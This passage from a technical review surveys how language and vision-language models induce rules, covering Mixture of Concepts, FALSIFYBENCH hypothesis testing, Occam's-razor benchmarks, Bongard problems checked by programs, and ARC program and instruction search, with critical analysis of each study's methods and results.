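Their alternative, Mixture of Concepts, varies the idea and leaves the wording alone:

1. The model reads the examples and lists $K$ elementary concepts that might help, all in one response.
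2. For each concept, a separate prompt shows the examples again with that concept as a hint. The model writes a hypothesis in English and a Python program.
3. A computer runs the programs, and the system submits one that fits every seen example.

The first step avoids most repetition because the model can see the concepts it has already listed. In one puzzle, where the rule is to output the length of the input list, the concept "arithmetic operations" leads to a wrong rule, while the fourth concept, about counting and length, leads to the right one. Wang and colleagues had also put a list of ideas in their prompt, but they used the same list for every task.

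Lee and colleagues tested the method on List Functions, MiniARC, MBPP+ (Python programming exercises) and Playgol-str (real-world text edits). The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved across the four, and the number of distinct rules among eight.

| Model | Solved, ordinary sampling | Solved, Mixture of Concepts | Distinct rules, ordinary sampling | Distinct rules, Mixture of Concepts |
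|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.2 | 43.7 | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 50.9 | 4.12 | 4.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6 | 44.6 | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43.7 | 47.8 | 3.81 | 4.53 |

Most of the individual gains are small for samples of 100 to 150 tasks. But the method did better in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, so the improvement is probably real, though modest. The added variety was also modest, with GPT-4o-mini gaining about a third of a distinct rule in every eight.

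Listing concepts might also help by making the model think before it answers. To test this, the researchers had each model write a single hypothesis at temperature 0, with and without a concept. Three of the four models changed by about a point on average. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.0 points, nearly as much as the 4.5 it gained with eight hypotheses. Variety is therefore a convincing explanation for the other three models, but much of GPT-4o-mini's gain may have come from the concept itself.

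When GPT-4o proposed the hypotheses and each method had a budget of eight, Refinement, the method of Qiu and colleagues, solved 52% of the list puzzles, compared with 53% for Mixture of Concepts and 47% for ordinary sampling. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 39%, compared with 43% for ordinary sampling. Lee and colleagues reran Refinement with one change to the original design, showing the model the seen examples while it translated a rule into code. They report that this improved performance significantly. The model no longer had to write the code from the English rule alone, so some of the improvement probably came from details that the English rules had left out.

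### Tests that can only agree

In list puzzles, the puzzle's designer supplies the examples that eliminate a wrong rule. A learner that chooses its own tests can also fail by choosing tests that its wrong rule will pass. Peter Wason showed this with people in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Many settled on something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tested it with triples such as 8, 10, 12. The true rule was any increasing sequence, so every such triple fitted it too.

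*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns this experiment into a game about categories. The player might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule covers all animals. On each turn the player states its current hypothesis and either proposes three new items to test or submits a guess at the rule. A second copy of the same model acts as referee. The game lasts up to 20 turns, and a wrong guess does not end it.

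Suppose the rule is "animals" and the player's hypothesis is "vertebrates". If the player tests three more vertebrates, the referee will accept them because they are also animals, and the player learns nothing. Three insects are a negative test, meaning that the hypothesis predicts the referee will reject them. The referee accepts them, which refutes the hypothesis. Three hammers are also a negative test, but the referee rejects them, which is consistent with both "vertebrates" and "animals". A player whose hypothesis is too narrow therefore has to test examples outside it, possibly more than once.

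Whether this advice helps depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. If the hypothesis is too broad, only positive tests can refute it. The games are designed to favour narrow first guesses, and nearly all models' hypotheses were too narrow on more than half of the turns. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not need such advice because they calculated which test would be most informative.

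Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 100 games with each of 12 models. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, won 68%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before they respond. The best model without this training, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%, and the others of its kind won 33% to 35%. Between 66% and 82% of those models' tests were positive, compared with 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's. Across the 12 models, the share of positive tests and the success rate had a rank correlation of −0.78.

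The referee also made mistakes. Most models gave the right verdict 85% to 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict could make a player abandon a good rule. The researchers found almost no effect of referee errors on success, but they checked only one test and one guess in each game. At 90% accuracy, a game with 15 verdicts would contain at least one error about 79% of the time. Their check would have missed most errors, so it is weak evidence that the errors did no harm.

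In lost games, models also more often held a rule that only partly overlapped the true one, covering some of its members along with things outside it. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a rule was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones. Rules with no overlap were also more common in lost games for most models, but the difference was smaller. A rule that is too narrow, by contrast, can be widened to the answer in steps, for example from birds to vertebrates to animals.

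Some hypotheses were about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one appeared in 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost and 98% of those lost by GLM-5, a Chinese reasoning model. This does not show that these hypotheses caused the losses. Lost games run for the full 20 turns, which gives a player more chances to propose one, and a player may turn to spelling only after its better ideas have failed.

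### Rules that fit but explain little

A search that checks only whether a rule fits can produce patchwork rules like those Qiu and colleagues saw from GPT-4. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, measured this problem with a benchmark called INABHYD. Each question describes a fictional world of categories, some of which belong to others, and lists facts that the description does not explain. The model has to supply the missing statements that would explain them.

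In one example, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy. A model could instead answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which accounts for every fact but doesn't predict whether gergits are rainy.

The second answer earns credit for weak accuracy, which requires only that the hypotheses explain all the observations. Strong accuracy requires the simplest set. A third measure, quality, gives partial credit according to how much work each hypothesis does:

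$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)}$$

Here $H$ is the model's set of hypotheses, $H^*$ is the simplest set, and $n(h)$ is the number of times $h$ is needed to derive the observations. A set that fails to explain everything scores zero. In the example, "dalpists are rainy" explains three facts, while each of the three narrower statements explains one, so the second answer scores 1/3. Three graduate-trained annotators chose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions. This measure matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for choosing by length alone.

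With one missing statement and a single level of categories, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Questions with several missing statements were much harder. With a second level of categories, most models fell from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of missing statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of cases but rarely found the simplest set of statements.

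Some errors were mistakes of logic, such as answering that all mammals are cats when the missing statement was that all cats are mammals. In others, the models repeated an observation as its own explanation or added unnecessary statements. One answer included both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy", when the question had already established that dropants are gompers. The extra statement makes the answer wrong under strong accuracy but changes none of its predictions. Answers that fail to generalise get the same score, though only they would mislead someone who relied on them.

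The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than the older Llama 3 70B on all three measures. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect in worlds with few levels, but their strong accuracy was lower and fell faster as levels were added. In systems that select rules by fit, a better model can therefore pass the check more often and still produce a more complicated rule than the examples require.

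### Whether longer reasoning hurts

Reasoning models also did better at finding hidden categories in *FALSIFYBENCH*. A year earlier, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*.

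The researchers invented rules for chess, poker, dice and blackjack, mixing ordinary rules with special ones in each game. A chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, or a poker hand of five consecutive primes might beat three of a kind. Models read a short record of play and stated the rules behind it. In chess, each type of piece appeared at least three times. GPT-4o then voted three times on whether each stated rule matched the true one.

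Most models found over 90% of the ordinary rules. On the special rules, the four reasoning models consistently did worse than four models without long reasoning. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model of reasoning as a series of small corrections. At step $k$, the model poses itself a question, and the answer moves its belief towards or away from the truth. The remaining error $e_k$ is

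$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ measures how relevant the question is, $\varepsilon_k$ is random error in answering it, and $\gamma_k$ is how far the model shifts its belief. A misleading question has a negative $\alpha_k$ and makes the error grow. Reasoning can therefore go wrong through bad questions, bad answers, or stopping at the wrong time. The researchers also derive a best length for reasoning, after which the expected error rises again.

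That last result needs an assumption that the equation does not supply. Suppose that belief is a single number and that $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the noise stay the same at every step. With $r = (1-\gamma\alpha)^2$ less than 1, the expected squared error after $N$ steps is

$$E_N = c + (E_0 - c)\,r^N, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2}{1-r}.$$

This always moves towards $c$. If the first guess is worse than $c$, every further step helps on average. An intermediate length can be best only if something changes along the way, for instance if the later questions are worse than the early ones. That may well happen, but showing it requires evidence from the models' reasoning.

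The researchers read failed chains of thought from three of the models. Bad answers accounted for roughly 80% or more of the failures in every game. The most common kind, at 40% to 61%, was "math overuse", in which a model does arithmetic on things like card suits or chess pieces. Other failures came from generalising too quickly or inventing rules without support. Stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8%, so by the researchers' count the length of the reasoning was seldom the problem.

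Giving the reasoning models a template for breaking down the problem, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice rose by 20 to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the others. The template and examples may have helped by showing what kind of rule to look for, so this result does not show that shorter reasoning is better in itself.

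The choice of models weakens the original claim. Three of the four reasoning models were small versions (a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini), and this DeepSeek-R1 was compared with the far larger DeepSeek-V3. Size could explain part of the gap, though it is a less obvious explanation for o3's losses to GPT-4o.

The grading may also have favoured vague answers. The paper's opening illustration presents GPT-4o's suggestion of "a special pattern — likely based on prime numbers" as a success for the rule about five consecutive primes. o3's rule in the same illustration was specific and wrong. A specific rule has more details that can be marked wrong, even though a vague one would be of little use for deciding who wins a hand. Testing the stated rules on new games would have shown which were better, but the design has no held-out cases.

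*The Curse of CoT* (2025) found a related disadvantage in prompting models to reason step by step. On tasks including List Functions, ARC and MiniARC, models were generally more accurate when they answered directly, and the gap widened as the number of examples grew. The gap sometimes disappeared for larger models such as GPT-4o. Loo and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 was less accurate when it stated a rule first. These results are for models without special training in reasoning. The main experiment in *The Curse of CoT* left out o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because they cannot answer directly.

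The later results show that reasoning does not always harm induction. On *FALSIFYBENCH*, the best reasoning model won 75% of its games and the best model without long reasoning won 41%. But these two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, as do the models in the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3 70B. A clean test would compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

Model size may explain much of the disagreement. In the category game, two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21% of their games, less than any model without long reasoning. The reasoning models that did badly at chess and poker were also mostly small. A long chain of thought gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake and build on it, while a stronger model can use it to test its rule and discard the rule if it fails.

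## 2026: checking visual rules with programs

Since no ready-made code can test a rule on Bongard's drawings, Langenfeld and colleagues had the vision-language model write the code itself, with new programs for every candidate rule. Their system handles a problem as follows:

1. The model sees all twelve drawings, along with the solutions of the three preceding problems, and writes six candidate rules. It writes six more with the solutions of three random problems in its prompt.
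2. For each candidate, the system sets aside one drawing from each side. The model sees the other ten with their labels and writes five Python programs that should sort drawings by the rule.
3. A program may leave numbers open, such as a cut-off for length. The model gives a range for each number, and an optimiser takes 15 steps to find the value that sorts the most drawings correctly.
4. If a program still makes mistakes, the model learns how many and rewrites it once. The optimiser then fits the numbers again.
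5. If the best programs sort at least 90% of the ten drawings correctly, they vote on the two drawings set aside.
6. If no program does that well, the model judges the two drawings itself after reasoning step by step. Its prompt contains the rule and the ten labelled drawings.
7. The system scores each rule on both sets of drawings and submits the best one.

The model also gets an example program to imitate. The system picks it from a collection of programs for 59 Bongard problems, choosing the one whose rule most resembles the candidate rule. The researchers wrote these programs by hand or edited them from the output of earlier versions.

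### Where "elongated" begins

Problem 11 contrasts elongated figures with compact ones. People see the difference easily, but a program needs a number. One common measure of compactness is

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{P^2}$$

where $A$ is the area of the figure and $P$ its perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a square 0.79. A rectangle scores 0.70 if it is twice as long as it is wide, 0.59 if three times, and 0.44 if five times. Suppose a program calls a figure elongated when $c$ is below a threshold $\theta$. With a threshold of 0.5, the three-to-one rectangle is compact, and with 0.65 it is elongated. Nothing in the word "elongated" settles which is right.

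The optimiser therefore takes the threshold from the drawings. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the program with threshold $\theta$. The aim is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_\theta(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

where $x_i$ is a drawing and $y_i$ its label. Bayesian optimisation estimates from the values tried so far how the score depends on $\theta$, and next tries a value that looks promising or about which little is known. This suits programs that are slow to run.

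Ten drawings only narrow the threshold to a range. If the elongated figures score at most 0.55 and the compact ones at least 0.70, any threshold between those values sorts them correctly, so a new figure that scores 0.6 could be classified as either elongated or compact.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system solved this problem. Its rule described shapes "longer in one dimension than the other". Read literally, that includes a 10 by 9 rectangle, which scores 0.78 and is compact under any of those thresholds. The program specifies how elongated a shape must be, which the worded rule leaves out.

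### Words and programs when the rule is known

To test the checking step separately, Langenfeld and colleagues gave the system the true rule and ten labelled drawings, then had it classify the other two. They repeated this six times per problem, so that the system classified every drawing once. The last column gives the main result, the number of problems solved without the true rule.

| Method | Drawings classified correctly, true rule given (%) | Problems solved, of 99 |
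|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.5 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, programs only | 72.7 | |
| GPT-4o, programs and words | 79.0 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 83.5 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, programs only | 82.1 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, programs and words | 86.5 | 51 |
| Average of 20 people | | 47 |

Programs alone did slightly worse than Claude's own judgment, but they succeeded on different problems. These are Claude's scores by type of rule, again with the true rule given:

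| Type of rule | Words (%) | Programs (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 74.4 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| Sameness | 84.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Concepts | 90.4 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Number | 87.8 | 75.6 | 83.3 |
| Size | 97.2 | 93.1 | 95.8 |

Geometry is easy to express in code, which probably explains the advantage on spatial relations. On number and size, the combined method did worse than words alone. Many of the number problems require dividing each drawing into parts in a different way, which is much harder to program. An accepted program always overrides the model's answer, so a program that fits nine drawings by accident can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

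For GPT-4o, programs did worse than words in all five categories. The combined method also did worse than words in three of them, which is hard to reconcile with its higher overall score.

The programs' accuracy may be partly due to the stored examples. The system searches the store for examples with similar rules, and in this test it searches with the true rule. Langenfeld and colleagues do not mention removing a problem's own program from the store first. If they left it in, the model was given a program for the same rule on up to 59 problems.

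### Twelve guesses or better tests

The rise from 44 to 51 took Claude past the human average, which Langenfeld and colleagues believe no earlier system had done. The best five of the 20 people averaged about 63.

According to the marks in the paper's appendix, the full system solved 13 problems that Claude alone had missed and lost six that Claude alone had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time. The two raters had disagreed about the rejected rule in nine of those 19 problems. For GPT-4o, the marks show 13 gains and seven losses. They also show that GPT-4o alone solved 25 problems, while the results table lists 24. Both models improved, so the system probably helps, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

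It is less clear that the programs caused the improvement. Claude alone stated one rule, while the full system could choose among twelve, had solutions from other problems in its prompts, and used programs to test its candidates. The researchers did not run a version that proposed twelve rules and judged them only in words, or one that judged them only with programs, so their results don't separate the effects of these differences.

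Extra candidates could explain much of the gain. In the earlier tests on the same problems, GPT-4o stated the right rule for 25 problems, but its lists of 20 candidates included the right rule for 53, so even a mediocre way of choosing from a list could have raised its score. Comparing the two models also suggests that programs were not the main cause. When the true rule was given, adding programs helped Claude twice as much as it helped GPT-4o, yet the full system raised their totals by about the same amount.

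The prompts included solutions to other problems, which sometimes revealed the answer. The system with Claude submitted "The triangle is positioned above the circle" for both problem 36 and problem 37, and the raters accepted it each time. One of the prompts for problem 37 contained the solution to problem 36. GPT-4o missed problem 11 but, after seeing its solution, solved problem 12 with the rule that the figure is "elongated or narrow". Langenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their system exploits the order of the problems, which Bongard arranged as a course for human readers. But a reader who fails a problem doesn't automatically receive its solution before the next one.

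Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved problem 8 both with and without the programs. All eight models in the earlier study had failed this left-or-right problem. The prompts here call the two sets positive and negative, so "left" and "right" could describe positions without also naming the sets. GPT-4o still missed the problem, so the wording cannot fully explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success.

The models' memory of Bongard's published solutions could also have contributed. The test with swapped sides does not rule this out, because the researchers supplied the rule and tested only the models on their own. A model that half remembers a solution would benefit from twelve attempts to recall it.

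### How a wrong rule can pass

Fitting a threshold makes it easier for a bad rule to pass the test. Suppose a program measures something irrelevant, such as the height of a figure when the rule is about its shape. When five positive and five negative drawings are sorted by height, their labels can appear in 252 different orders. In ten of these, some threshold puts at least nine drawings on the correct side, so the program has about a 4% chance of passing if the optimiser finds the best threshold. If five programs measure five unrelated things, the chance that at least one passes is 18%. Testing on the two drawings set aside would catch many of these accidental passes, but the system tests up to 60 programs per problem, and the model has access to the labelled drawings when it writes them.

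Problem 75, in which a triangle sits on the concave side of an arc, may show such a failure. Langenfeld and colleagues say that the model never proposed this concept, but the rule printed for Claude in the appendix contains every part of the concept. In that rule, however, the concave side "faces away from the triangle" instead of toward it.

Applied correctly, this rule would put all twelve drawings on the wrong side. Almost any other candidate should have scored higher, yet the system submitted this one. A program may have had the direction right because the model had seen the labels when it wrote the code. Or perhaps no program passed, and the model sorted the last two drawings by their resemblance to the others. The model may also have consistently misjudged which side of an arc is concave. In each case, the score did not measure the rule as a reader would understand it.

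### Does the program make the reason real?

A model's stated rule may be to separate spirals from other shapes when its predictions actually depend on some accidental cue. Asking the model to state and apply rules doesn't show whether the stated rule governs its predictions. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that executable rules can remedy this kind of problem, because a program provides a "verifiable link between reasoning and outcome". People can also inspect the program's intermediate steps, which makes failures easier to diagnose.

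The argument is sound for the program itself. The same code produces the same label every time, and changing the code changes the label in a predictable way. One of the stored programs, which finds three points in a line, has a setting for the "maximum allowed difference in slopes" that the rest of the code never uses. A reader can discover this by following the code, but it is much harder to detect a phrase that has no effect in a sentence.

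The argument does not apply to the sentence, which the system submits as its solution. The model writes each program from both the sentence and the labelled drawings, as GPT-4 did in Hypothesis Search, so the drawings can add details missing from the sentence or contradict it.

When no program passes, the system falls back on direct prediction, in which the model can answer from the labelled drawings without using the rule. Langenfeld and colleagues adopted this combination of programs and direct prediction from work on ARC, where the two methods had solved different tasks. The combination raises accuracy, but they do not report how many labels came from programs and how many from the fallback. The system would have to mark the source of each label for a user who wanted reasons as well as answers.

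### Classifying only through the rule

A system without a fallback appeared a few months earlier. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, let the vision-language model recognise things in photographs but not decide how to classify them. The method has three stages:

1. The model looks at all the labelled images and lists words that might matter: up to ten objects, ten properties and ten actions.
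2. It then looks at each image separately and reports which of those words apply. One image might become "birthday cake; candles, colourful".
3. A search program combines the words with operations such as "and", "not", "exists" and "count". It looks for up to ten seconds and keeps the rule that classifies the most examples correctly.

Ties go to the rule with the higher prior weight, which depends on its words. If a word $e$ applies to $n_{\text{pos}}$ of the $N_{\text{pos}}$ positive images and to $n_{\text{neg}}$ negative ones, its weight is

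$$w(e) = \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}.$$

A word that applies to all six positive images and one negative image scores 0.86, while a word that applies to only one positive and one negative image scores 0.08.

To classify a new image, the model identifies which words apply and the program computes the answer. The examples can affect that answer only through the word list and the program, both of which a person can read. Together they form a language bottleneck, though the language is partly formal.

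The baseline also required an explicit rule. The model wrote the rule in ordinary English, then judged in response to a second prompt whether a new image followed it. The comparison is therefore between rules written as sentences and rules written as programs, with the same model examining the images in both cases. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five open models. Guessing would score 50%.

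| Dataset | Tasks | Rule as a sentence | Rule as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| People acting on objects | 166 | 64.3 | 72.9 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 200 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Bongard-RWR | 60 | 50.1 | 53.3 |
| Logical rules on photographs | 10 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| Logical rules on rendered objects | 3 | 48.5 | 75.2 |

The largest gain comes from only three tasks. Without them, the average gain is less than 3 points for four of the five models and about 10 for the fifth. On Bongard-RWR, whose concepts are closest to Bongard's own, both methods are near chance. Wüst and colleagues attribute the weak result on Bongard-OpenWorld partly to wrong labels, such as a "pink ribbon" task whose test images both show white ribbons.

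They also ran a kind of ablation that Langenfeld's study lacks, giving the models the same word lists for each image but asking them to state the rule without a search. The gain disappeared, with average scores between 56% and 62%, so the word lists were not the source of the improvement. Unlike prompting, the search writes rules as programs and tests a great many of them on the examples, and either difference could explain the gain.

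For GPT-5, the method used far fewer tokens than long reasoning. On the rendered objects, GPT-5 scored 65.0% with about 98,000 tokens of reasoning. A version without reasoning scored 68.3% with about 8,000 tokens when a program did the classifying. The difference in accuracy is only two images out of 60.

### Exact rules built from inexact words

A faithful program can still be wrong. Given 20 labelled images for the concept of carrying a surfboard, one model wrote a program that accepted any image in which somebody was holding something. Anyone who read that program could have predicted its mistakes. With 100 images, the model found a better rule, which required a person to be holding a surfboard or standing with one.

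A reader can also correct such a program. On the rendered objects, Qwen3-VL's programs sometimes relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to separate the examples. When the researchers deleted those two words from the list and searched again, accuracy rose by 13.3 points. This comes close to the edit test for hypothesis-following, because changing the readable part of the system changed its answers as intended.

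The words in the program remain a weak point. "Round" applies to whatever the vision-language model labels round, and the code doesn't show what that includes. InternVL3 listed "small" and "large" as relevant properties but often failed to attach them to objects. In the prompt for recognising objects, one worked example tells the model to leave out a visible cup if none of the listed properties applies to it, so a program that checks for a cup could reject a picture of one. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes the wider problem that a predicate invented by a system can come to mean something different from what a person would take it to mean.

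Langenfeld's programs mostly avoid this because they compute lengths and positions from the pixels. But code that traces black outlines on white paper would not find a surfboard on a beach. The word-based programs can find one, but Wüst and colleagues note that they handle spatial relations poorly because they keep no record of separate objects. Langenfeld's programs helped Claude most with spatial relations.

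Other systems have some of the same parts. *Pix2Code* (2024), the forerunner of the word-based method, also induces a program, which it can then translate into a sentence. It needs object detectors built for its images. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a vision-language model recognises concepts, and a logical circuit applies a rule that people supply.

Newer models may still need help examining images precisely. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting regions and connected components, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. Standard image-processing code can count connected components. On the abstract puzzles in *VRIQ* (2026), three leading models of 2026 averaged 53%. Neither benchmark shows how those models would do on Bongard problems with the help of programs.

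In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) use programs to draw scenes rather than classify them. They train a model to find the rule in a Bongard-style problem and, separately, to write a program that draws new scenes from a rule stated in words. Fixed code then checks whether the scenes obey the rule. After training, their main model picked the right rule from a list for 85% of problems with familiar rules, and 71% of the scenes it drew from such rules were correct. For new combinations of familiar rules, the figures were 66% and 38%.

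The drawing program has no access to the puzzle's examples, so it cannot fill in missing details from them. But it uses the true rule, which the researchers supply, rather than the rule the model found. If it drew from the model's sentence instead, the scenes would show how the model interprets that sentence, including where it sets the boundary of a word like "elongated".

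## 2024 to 2026: ARC, from thousands of programs to single model calls

On ARC, a computer can compare a program's output with the correct grid cell by cell, so a search can succeed even if nearly all its candidates are wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used this in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he had GPT-4o write 2,048 Python programs for each task and ran them all on the seen examples. Wang and colleagues had started from 64 candidates per task.

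Greenblatt scored 43% on a leaderboard based on 100 unpublished tasks and run by ARC Prize, which runs contests on the benchmark. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists his score on the 400 public evaluation tasks as 42%. These tasks are harder than the training tasks that Wang and colleagues used.

GPT-4o reasoned about each task in words before writing a program, but the computer tested only the program, so a muddled explanation followed by a working program counted as a success. Because running a program takes almost no compute, the system also didn't need to choose among English rules, a step where Wang and colleagues had lost some correct ones.

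Suppose a model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts. A batch of 64 would contain a correct one 6% of the time, and a batch of 2,048 would 87% of the time. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Tasks that vary very widely in difficulty would produce this pattern, since each doubling would let the model solve another group of them. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark by brute force would take over 100 million programs per task, more than 15 doublings beyond 2,048.

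### Writing the program or writing the grid

When a program search fails, it sometimes finds no program that fits the examples, so the failure can be detected. Direct prediction always gives an answer and has no such check. Li and colleagues, including Kevin Ellis, trained one network for each method and kept everything else the same.

The researchers began with 100 ARC training tasks. For each one, they wrote an English description of the rule, a Python program that solves the task, and another program that generates new input grids. Language models then recombined the descriptions into new ones and wrote both programs for each new description. Running these programs produced the grids for 100,000 synthetic tasks, and the researchers later built a set of 400,000.

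Both networks started as copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained on the same problems. Each one read the seen examples $E$ and a new input $x'$. The induction network learned to write the program $f$, and the transduction network learned to write the output grid $y'$. Training minimised

$$-\log i_\theta(f \mid E, x') \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log t_\theta(y' \mid E, x')$$

where $i_\theta$ and $t_\theta$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct text.

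For a test task, the induction network writes thousands of programs, and a computer keeps those that fit every seen example. The combined system answers with the output of a program that fits, or with the transduction network's grid if none does. The table gives the percentage of the 400 public evaluation tasks solved with two guesses per task.

| Version | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
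| Descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 26.5 |
| Scaled up | 38.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 |

The combined system did better because the two networks solved different tasks. Judging by the scores in the top two rows, they shared fewer than half of their successes, assuming the combined system solved nothing both had missed. When Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points, copies of the same type tended to solve the same tasks, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result.

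The scaled-up version trained on more problems and sampled 20,000 programs per task. Its transduction network also adjusted its weights to each new task before answering. By the same calculation, transduction could also have solved up to 64% of the tasks that induction solved, so the two networks may have become more alike as they improved. Their combined score was close to the average person's 60.2%, though the best people scored nearly 98%.

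In tests on ConceptARC, induction did best on concepts such as counting, which are easy to express in code. Transduction was better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A program needs an exact definition of "more horizontal", much as Langenfeld's programs needed a threshold for "elongated".

This system also used English, but mostly before the test, to describe the synthetic tasks it was trained on. When GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o-mini wrote these descriptions, the induction network, which writes rules, gained 7.7 points and the transduction network gained less than 2. GPT-4o-mini wrote the code in both cases, so the gains came from richer descriptions.

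The system's programs that fitted the seen examples usually gave the right output on the test too, but about 9% did not. In about half of the tasks where this happened, most of the fitting programs were still right, so a majority vote would have removed the error. But the search needed a lot of computing power. Under the limits of ARC Prize's contest, with only a few hundred programs per task, induction solved 4% of the private tasks and transduction 18%. The combined system solved 19%, so transduction could have produced nearly all its answers without a rule.

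### From Python back to English

Jeremy Berman's 2024 system also searched Python programs, but it used the best ones to write better ones. ARC Prize reports that it scored 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% without the system. In 2025 he replaced the programs with English instructions. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes the new search:

1. Grok-4, a model from xAI, reads the examples and writes 30 candidate instructions.
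2. Further calls to Grok-4 carry out each instruction on the seen inputs. An instruction's score depends on how many outputs are right, with partial credit for the share of correct cells.
3. If no instruction is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the best five separately. Its prompt shows the outputs that the instruction produced, the correct outputs, and the differences between them.
4. If there is still no perfect instruction, Grok-4 reads the five best together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

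The search produces at most 40 instructions. Writing them takes up to 36 prompts, and for a task with three seen examples, scoring them takes up to 120 more calls. That is far fewer candidates than Greenblatt's 2,048, but each one takes much more compute to test.

Berman made the change because of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark that appeared in 2025 (the original is now called ARC-AGI-1). He found that many of the new rules depended on context and pattern recognition, and that they became long and brittle when written in Python. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a task that shows the appeal of English. A person might see its shapes as spaceships with coloured particles near the exhaust. The solver has to remove the particles and use them to extend the nose in the direction of travel. A program would need code to work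 out which cells belong to the nose, which an English rule can refer to by name.

Berman's new system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% at $200 per task. On ARC-AGI-2, Berman's system scored 29.4%. The previous best was 25%, and the best language model alone scored 16%. Berman gives no cost for ARC-AGI-2. Each of its evaluation sets has 120 tasks, so his system's lead over the previous best was about five tasks, or roughly one standard error.

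Berman changed the model as well as switching from Python to English, so the rise from 53.6% to 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't measure the benefit of English alone. A Python search by Eric Pang was also among the leading systems of 2025. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from Trelis, states that evolving English instructions was "not possible with models weaker than Grok 4". That would fit GPT-4's poor results in 2023 when it carried out English rules itself, since English rules need a stronger model than Python programs do.

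An unreliable applier also makes the scores unreliable. If Grok-4 carried out a correct instruction without mistakes on 90% of grids, that instruction would get a perfect score on three seen examples only 73% of the time. Partial credit can also mislead. If a task changes 12 cells in a 20 by 20 grid, the instruction "copy the input" gets 97% of the cells right.

Berman writes that the applier treats each seen input as if it were the test input. If the applier's prompt includes the other examples, as an ordinary test prompt would, the system has no language bottleneck, and a vague instruction can still succeed.

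Even so, Berman's search went back to storing, testing and revising the rule in English, which Greenblatt's had not done.

### Refinement with and without a rule

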